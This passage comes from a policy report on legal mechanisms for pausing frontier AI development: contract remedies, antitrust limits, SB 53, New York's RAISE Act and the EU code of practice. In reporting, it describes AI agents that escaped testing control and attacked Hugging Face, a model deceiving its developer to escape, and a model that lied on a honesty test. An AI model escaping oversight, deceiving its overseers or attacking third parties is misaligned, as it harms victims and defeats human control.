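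The companies could avoid this argument by writing a fixed sum into the contract. American courts enforce such clauses if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and they are readier to do so when the loss is hard to measure. They refuse if the sum is really a punishment, but a pausing contract may need a punishment to deter cheating. Suppose cheating would gain B $2 billion and cost A $2 billion, and A has an even chance of finding out. With a fixed payment of $2 billion, B would pay $1 billion on average and still gain $1 billion. The payment would have to be $4 billion to cancel B's expected gain, and a court might well refuse to enforce a payment of twice A's loss.

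The companies could reduce this problem in two ways. They could set the payments to match the expected losses, so that if B's cheating would cost four other signatories $1 billion each, B would owe $4 billion in total. They could also choose English law to govern the contract. Since a 2015 decision by the UK Supreme Court, English judges have asked whether the payment is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and that interest can be wider than compensation.

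Escrow would make the money easier to collect. Each company would deposit its payment with a neutral holder before the pause began, and the holder would release it once someone had ruled on the alleged breach. This would help if A fears years of litigation, but it wouldn't make an unlawful penalty lawful. It would also require cash up front, which a smaller developer may not have.

The ruling could come from arbitrators, private judges whom the parties choose. They could understand the technology, work quickly and keep trade secrets out of open court. More than 170 countries, including China, have joined a 1958 convention under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, so arbitration might suit a pause that included a Chinese developer. But arbitrators cannot seize money or shut down a data centre. The winner needs a court to do that, and a court can refuse to enforce an award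 that conflicts with its country's public policy.

A court order to stop would be the best remedy, since money can't undo the release of a dangerous model. Trade secret law offers a way to measure a head start. In 1965 a federal appeals court upheld a two-year order against a company that had used 3M's secrets to develop a rival tape recorder. The judges thought honest competitors would need about that long to build such a machine. By the same reasoning, a company that had trained a model in secret for four months might have to wait four months before releasing it.

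But the other companies would have to discover the training before they could ask for the order. The judge would have to describe the forbidden work in reasonable detail, which raises the problem with "similar" again. B would also still have its model and could use it internally to speed up its research, where a breach of the order would be hard to detect.

Members of the public would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model, but they could not normally sue for breach of the contract. In a 1928 New York case, the owner of a warehouse that had burned down sued a water company that had promised the city it would supply the fire hydrants, claiming that the company had failed to provide enough water. The court held that the owner could not sue, because the company had made its promise to the city and had not taken on a duty to each resident. AI companies could name the public as a beneficiary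 of their contract, but they would then face claims from millions of people, so they are more likely to rule such claims out.

If A and B both found the pause too expensive, they could also agree to cancel the contract immediately, and nobody else would have a right to object. The contract would protect each company from being overtaken by the other, but it would protect the public only as long as at least one company wanted to enforce it.

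None of these remedies would be available if the pause itself were illegal, because courts refuse to enforce a contract when doing so would carry out the very conduct that antitrust law forbids.

### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, since a shop that agrees to buy from one baker buys less from the others. The Supreme Court therefore reads the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Someone who sues under Section 1 has to show that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

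Courts have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain kinds of agreement without hearing any justification. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The Court has reasoned that such agreements do harm so reliably that judges needn't examine each one.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason. The challenger first shows that the agreement harms competition. The companies may then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The challenger can reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction. Finally, the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefit.

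The Supreme Court has sometimes applied the rule of reason even to limits on output. *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) concerned a plan that limited how many football games each college team could show on television. Teams can't run a league unless they agree on some rules, so the Court looked at the plan's purposes and effects, but it still found the plan illegal.

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price. It argued that clients would otherwise choose the cheapest engineer and that the resulting work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the association could not defend its ban by arguing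 otherwise.

Felstead thinks a court might treat AI companies more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who were never their customers. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because people who drive over a bridge don't hire its engineer either, and the Court still rejected the defence. The possible disaster is larger in the case of AI, but no court has yet decided whether that matters.

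The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the Sherman Act's standards, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, and a private party that wins gets three times its loss. If a pause reduced the value of a subscription by $2 a month for each of 10 million customers over six months, the customers would lose $120 million and the companies would owe them $360 million.

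### How each version would fare

Antitrust law hardly restricts companies that pause separately under public pressure. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself suggest an agreement. A conditional promise is riskier, even when a company makes it in public. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only rival how the two could end a price war. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude. Anthropic's promise to slow down if others did has a similar form, although it concerned safety rather than price.

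OpenAI's promise to step aside for a careful rival shows how quickly a company can go from making its own decision to making an agreement with a competitor. Felstead argues that a promise to "stop competing" could count as OpenAI's own decision. But OpenAI also promised to "start assisting" the rival and to work out the details in case-by-case agreements. The rival would presumably have to consent to the help, and the two companies would then have agreed that one of them would stop making its product.

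A contract to pause is the clearest case, because competitors would be promising in writing to limit what they develop and sell. A court might apply the per se rule without considering the danger that prompted the pause. The companies could reply that judges have no experience of such contracts and should examine this one in full, as the Supreme Court did with college football. If they won that argument, they would still have to overcome the precedent set by *Professional Engineers*.

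The shared auditor gives the companies a somewhat better argument, because the tests would be objective and no company would decide when a rival had to stop. But separate contracts don't guarantee protection from antitrust liability. Apple signed separate contracts with five book publishers, and in 2015 an appeals court upheld a finding that it had organised a single conspiracy to raise the price of e-books. Under the auditor scheme, each company's contract would require it to stop when a rival's model failed, so the contracts would link competitors in writing. The companies could remove that link by having the auditor publish every result and letting each company decide how to respond. The scheme would then rely on public pressure again, though the public would have better information.

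A company that pauses because the law requires it has not conspired with anyone. Companies may also lobby together for such a law. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that Section 1 does not prohibit joint appeals to government, even when the companies want a law that would reduce competition.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects milder kinds of cooperation. Under the Act, courts judge research joint ventures by the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government owe only single damages if they lose. Felstead thinks that designing safety tests together would probably qualify. A pause would not qualify, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict what the partners sell. Felstead would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and allow outside review.

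### Does a credible pause prove its own illegality?

Felstead identifies a dilemma in these rules. A pause is more likely to hold if companies commit to it firmly, report failures to each other, check each other's compliance and punish cheating. But each of these measures is also evidence of an agreement and its terms.

Antitrust law can obstruct a pause because a pause has much the same structure as a price-fixing cartel. Every member of a cartel would do better by secretly undercutting the others, just as every company in a pause would do better by secretly training. Both groups need to notice cheating and respond to it, and antitrust law deliberately makes this difficult. Courts won't enforce a cartel's terms, and the Justice Department offers leniency to the first member that confesses. These rules keep prices down, but they would also weaken a pause that everyone else wanted.

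Felstead is right about promises to stop and penalties for breaking them, since neither makes sense without an agreement. The point is weaker for verification. Anthropic can admit embedded evaluators without coordinating with competitors, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes. If several companies did this and let the evaluators publish their findings, each would learn much of what it needed to know about the others. None would have a duty to stop, but a company that wanted to stop could do so with less fear of being fooled.

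A Section 1 violation requires both an agreement and an unreasonable restraint of trade. Companies that signed a contract to pause would probably announce it, so the dispute would be over whether the contract was unreasonable. A contract that named the test, covered only models with the dangerous capability and expired after 90 days would be easier to defend than a vague understanding to take things slowly. Such detail would help the companies only if the court applied the rule of reason. Under the per se rule, it would just make the challenger's case easier to prove.

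A company's lawyers might therefore advise against signing even if they expected to win in court, because the company would risk years of litigation and triple damages for a benefit that went mostly to other people. Felstead thinks fear of such lawsuits deters companies from cooperating in ways that courts would probably allow.

### The European rule

European competition law is harsher than American law in one respect and more flexible in another. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include limits on "technical development", which comes close to describing a pause. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the others.

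But Article 101 has an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than they need to and leave enough competition in place. The Commission applied it to washing-machine makers that had agreed to stop producing their least efficient models, and its decision, published in 2000, counted the environmental benefit. AI companies could argue that an agreement to pause dangerous models resembles the washing-machine agreement more than the diesel-engine one. The exception would be harder to use if every leading developer had stopped work, because little competition might remain. European approval would also not protect the companies in an American court.

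### The lawsuit of September 2026

These ideas reached court on 18 September, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all such subscribers in the United States. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI slowdown* reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

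The subscribers object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*), but not to a company slowing down on its own. They also cite the July statement by AI companies' staff as a sign that coordination began earlier. Its signatories had written about competitive pressure to explain why they wanted the government's help, and the subscribers use their words as evidence of a conspiracy.

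On the public record, the subscribers have a weak case. A court would want to know what the companies had agreed to do, and neither Musk's nor Altman's public reply to Amodei sets a definite limit on anything. The subscribers would also have to show that an agreement caused any slowdown. Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI paused some training and work on its next model after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI had its own reason to slow down.

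Private talks between the companies could be more useful to the subscribers. On 15 September, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. If the case goes far enough, the subscribers' lawyers could demand the records of those talks.

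In the latest reported ruling, the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether the companies had agreed to anything.

### Who wants an exemption, and who doesn't

Amodei's essay anticipated this problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, interprets this as permission for rival labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. A waiver that covers only discussion would not permit the labs to adopt those limits, so two companies could meet lawfully under it and still break the law by carrying out what they decided.

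Earlier that year, some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

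Current and former officials were mostly unconvinced, for different reasons. A legal analysis on Mondaq collects their statements.

| Official | Position | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the FTC | Regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would keep competitors out |
| Stanley Woodward | Head of the Justice Department's antitrust division | Existing law can accommodate safety work, and any lab with a concern "would get a meeting" |
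| Jonathan Kanter | Woodward's predecessor under President Biden | Companies needn't coordinate to make safe products, and the law already permits legitimate safety work |
| Lina Khan | Ferguson's predecessor under President Biden | Existing laws already cover dangerous products, with no exception for AI |

Woodward added on 17 September that no company had asked for a meeting. This was awkward for companies that blamed antitrust law for their slow progress on safety, though they had contacted regulators by October.

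The officials have a good case on sharing warnings and testing models, since members of the Frontier Model Forum already share warnings, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, all without an exemption. Their answers mostly don't address pausing. Kanter's assurance covers legitimate work on safety and security, which may not include a promise to delay a product. Khan's point about dangerous products is true, but a court usually hears such a case after the product has hurt someone.

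David Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that each company had a selfish reason to slow down on its own, since it would face enormous claims if its model carried out a damaging cyberattack. But he contradicted himself in the same post by telling the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it." Section 1 forbids the two leading competitors from agreeing not to build a product.

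In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether a safety slowdown needed special protection. Most of them were also against an exemption, but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One feared that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, other social and economic goals would soon be used the same way. Another thought AI companies had already shown they lacked the incentive to be careful, and preferred direct regulation.

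### The fear of a cartel of leaders

Critics outside government made Ferguson's point more bluntly. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls Amodei's plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to impose them on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that such rules would crush new companies and might also hurt developers of open models, which anyone can download. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies share the worry.

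This criticism combines two different dangers. A rule that requires every developer to host evaluators at a cost of $20 million a year would favour the leaders, because a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of it and a start-up with $100 million would pay 20%. A pause that binds only the leaders would help smaller rivals by giving them time to catch up. Customers would lose, because they would wait longer for better models and might pay more for the old ones.

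The fear of abuse has a basis in history. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the private body that writes America's model electrical code with new members recruited to vote against plastic pipes. The steel-pipe makers said that plastic was a fire risk. A maker of plastic pipes won an antitrust verdict, which the Supreme Court let stand in 1988. An AI company on a committee that decided which models were too dangerous would face a similar temptation whenever a rival's cheaper model came up for review.

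A narrow exemption could guard against this by excluding prices and customers, requiring independent tests and ending automatically after a year or two. These conditions would also make the exemption less useful to a cartel and more persuasive to Ferguson. They would not help much with China, because an American exemption cannot bring a Chinese developer into the pause.

### Where guidance stood in early December

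Guidance from the agencies was the option with the widest support, but less of it was available to AI companies in December 2026 than in 2023. For 24 years the agencies had published guidelines explaining how they judged collaborations between competitors. They withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the FTC, dissented and warned that this would leave businesses "grasping in the dark", according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Ferguson also dissented, which is consistent with opposing an exemption, since guidelines describe what the law allows without changing it.

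The old guidelines would not have helped the leading AI companies much anyway. According to Felstead, the guidelines offered a safe zone to collaborators that together held no more than 20% of a market, or to research projects with at least three independent competitors. A pause that left out enough leading developers to meet either test would not achieve much.

On 23 February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comment on new guidance, according to the Mercatus Center. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. In July the agencies were still working on the update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had published no replacement by early December.

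Woodward was also considering an update to a 2014 cybersecurity statement, in which the two agencies reassured companies that they could normally share technical details of attacks, such as malware signatures. Congress added a legal exemption for this kind of sharing in 2015. The statement would be a good model for warnings about jailbreaks or stolen model weights but a poor model for a pause, because it covers technical facts and discourages companies from discussing output or strategic plans. Mondaq's analysis makes a similar distinction, treating release dates and the pace of development as riskier topics.

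A company that wanted an answer sooner could describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and request a business review letter. The department could reply that it did not currently intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declined to say. Felstead suspects that companies have held back because a refusal to say would leave them worse off than not asking. The department can also change its mind after a favourable letter. A new head of the antitrust division could make that more likely, and President Trump nominated Adam Candeub for the post in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

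A letter or guidelines from the antitrust agencies would not stop private parties or state attorneys general from suing. A judge might find the agencies' view persuasive but would not have to follow it. Only Congress could firmly protect a contract to pause from such lawsuits, or make the contract unnecessary by requiring the pause by law.

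## Promises that law now enforces in California and the European Union

AI companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily when California and the European Union required them to do so and set penalties for failing to comply. Neither needed a treaty, because a legislature can bind any company that does business in its territory, even one that never promised anything. No law yet requires AI companies to pause together, however.

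### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*SB 53*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. In the act's opening findings, lawmakers wrote that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that some did not report consistently enough to protect the public. The heaviest duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

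Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. It still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but it now breaks the law if it doesn't follow them. The framework must cover ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

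SB 53 also requires a company to publish its safety report by the time it releases a model, a deadline that the earlier pledges left out. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its report. A company must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

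SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, however. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed, or if the harm comes from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of one event causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company must also report a model that deceives it to escape the company's controls, but only if the deception clearly raises the catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the attack under the law.

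Staff may be the only people who know that a company has ignored its framework. The Act protects employees who tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or their managers, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Once such an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Lawmakers removed protection for contractors from the bill, and employees in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

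A company that breaks its framework, fails to report or makes a false statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, put Anthropic's revenue earlier in 2026 at a yearly rate of nearly $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

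Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so a company can't use SB 53 against a rival that breaks its own safety framework. The rival's incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. SB 53 therefore gives the state more information than the pledges did, but gives competitors little more than they can read in published frameworks and safety reports.

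### The first accusations

In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the Midas Project thought this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called its wording "ambiguous". Gallagher, presenting the Midas Project's evidence, adds that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to test for this ability.

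Another gap appeared the same month, when Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but leaves each company to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough.

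A second accusation against OpenAI followed in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to comply with the law, describes three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to its next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

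The accusation is plausible, because SB 53 requires a company to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework. If OpenAI assigned tiers, it should have reported them. If it didn't, it can point out that its framework limits the use of tiers to cases "where appropriate and practicable". Only the Attorney General can take the dispute to court.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter version in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company's first violation can now cost it up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and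 each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

New York still gives companies less time to report an incident. It also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office may be the most important difference, because it could make vague duties more exact without waiting for the legislature.

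| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| **Time to report an incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
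| **Who enforces it** | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

### The European code and the fines behind it

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to do so. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

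Signing the code is voluntary, but companies have to obey the AI Act either way. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting especially to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it, calling the code too restrictive and saying it set Europe "down the wrong path", according to TechInformed. No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list.

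A signatory can follow the code to show that it obeys the Act. A company that doesn't sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies can usually avoid the duties in a pledge by not signing it, as they could with the Seoul commitments. Meta refused to sign the European code but still has duties under the Act, so it gave up only the simplest way of meeting them.

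Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million. These fines are large enough to affect a company's decisions about safety spending, but California's probably are not.

### Does the AI Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The incidents of summer 2026 were the Commission's first big test. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told officials about their agents' attacks before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the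 Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's opposing view that the rules don't apply during a test, but do apply once a model escapes from it and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face.

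That reading makes practical sense, since an attack harms its victim whether or not the model was on sale. But it is harder to fit to the text. A company normally puts a product on the market by supplying it to someone, and OpenAI never meant to supply this model to Hugging Face. The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but OpenAI could reply that it intended to test the model in isolation.

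The Commission might do better to rely on the code, whose signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar argument, that the incidents showed a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the attack on Hugging Face took place in July, before the Commission's power to fine began, so OpenAI could argue that it can be fined only for what it did or failed to do after that power began.

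### When a false promise is illegal

A company can also face legal action over a promise that no AI law covers. American consumer protection law bans deceptive business practices, and a public assurance about safety can be deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them.

California used this route on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit makes two claims, one for public nuisance over OpenAI's testing and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which is much older than SB 53. It makes no claim under SB 53 itself. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The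 company had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI objects that California has singled it out over a problem every major lab has found, and says it has been open about its efforts to fix the problem, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims yet.

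The suit could cost OpenAI more than a case under SB 53, because courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 400 violations by one defendant would match a single maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices.

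Bonta may also be able to enforce a firmer promise. When he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that provided for an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

Deception law doesn't cover every broken promise, though, because breaking a promise doesn't prove that it was false when the company made it. If a company sincerely promises to pause at a certain threshold, but changes its mind two years later and announces the change, it may not have deceived anybody. Courts also tend to dismiss general boasts, such as a claim to take safety seriously, because no reasonable customer would rely on them.

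Investors face similar obstacles. In an ordinary securities fraud case, they have to show that the company made a false statement knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. Federal law also protects many forecasts that come with proper warnings, but not those made in a company's first public share sale. Buyers in such a sale can sue over a materially false statement in the offering document without proving intent. Anthropic, which has reportedly filed to sell shares, therefore has good reason to check every safety promise it repeats to investors.

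Under either kind of law, a company can avoid future liability by withdrawing a promise instead of keeping it.

### Promising less

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to write weaker frameworks, because they must follow what they write. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force. Now that it is, a lawyer might well advise xAI to leave the numerical limit out of its framework.

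The clearest evidence of this effect is that Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two frameworks. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary safety policy". Gallagher calls the compliance document much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. In May OpenAI followed with a Frontier Governance Framework designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and left the practices that go further to its Preparedness Framework.

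Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law would stop companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". Yet it put its most detailed commitments in a separate document from the one it offered for legal compliance, and in February 2026 it dropped the separate document's promise to pause. The law probably didn't cause that change, since Anthropic blamed its competitors and had already separated the two documents. But the separation made it less likely that California could object.

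California law may still apply to the voluntary policies. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and a prosecutor could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description whatever Anthropic calls it. The Act also bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This would bar Anthropic from lying about having followed its voluntary policy, even if the law doesn't require it to follow that policy.

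OpenAI's case also offers some evidence against the perverse effect. Its legal framework covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, two risks that the European code requires signatories to consider. The law seems to have made OpenAI write about more dangers, although the company calls its approach to manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". A legal list of topics can therefore widen a framework, but firm promises require a legal minimum standard.

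Gallagher wants an independent body to write such standards, as one does for American accountants. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to write them well. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a first step that trusts companies to design their own safeguards while producing evidence for later laws. They also say California needs to get better at checking what companies tell it.

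### Proposals for a federal law

Dario Amodei also used to favour laws that mainly required disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that the dangers had been too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for lawmakers to know what else to demand. He now wanted the government to regulate powerful models more like aircraft. Independent testers would examine them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed.

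Anthropic took a weaker bill to Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Safety advocates complained that it fell short of the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft did not require evaluators to have a licence, whereas Amodei's essay had called for testers that were part of the government or authorised and inspected by it. Officials would have had to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before they could block it. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

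In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a more demanding law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing. The speed limit might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

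Amodei took a clearer position on state laws in his second essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both points. If Congress instead overrode the state laws and passed something like the October draft, companies could have weaker duties than they do now.

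Like any legal requirement to pause, a speed limit would bind American rivals that refuse to sign an agreement, and it would avoid the antitrust problem. It would still need a definition of "much stronger", and companies would have a reason to release several smaller improvements, each just below the threshold. Developers outside the United States could also continue unless their governments passed similar laws or agreed to a treaty.

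## Chemicals: an industry code and a treaty in the same industry

American chemical companies have been subject to both kinds of agreement for almost thirty years. They follow an industry code called Responsible Care, which their trade association wrote, and they admit inspectors under a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. Few other industries allow such a close comparison between what companies promised each other and what states agreed to require of them.

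The comparison is still far from a controlled experiment, because Responsible Care deals with pollution and accidents, while the treaty deals with weapons. Almost every chemical plant releases something toxic, and releasing less of it often costs money. Hardly any company wants to make nerve gas, so for an ordinary manufacturer the ban means little more than paperwork and an occasional inspection. If the treaty has worked better than the code, that may be because it had the easier task. A promise to slow down AI development is more like a promise to pollute less, since it restricts the company's main business. It is fairer to compare how companies are monitored under each arrangement and what happens to those that break the rules.

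### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish between companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

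The chemical industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) says the association wanted to improve public opinion and expected stricter regulation. The programme is still running and has spread to other countries. However, *Voluntary Codes*, a book on private governance, notes that many national associations do not require their members to join the programme.

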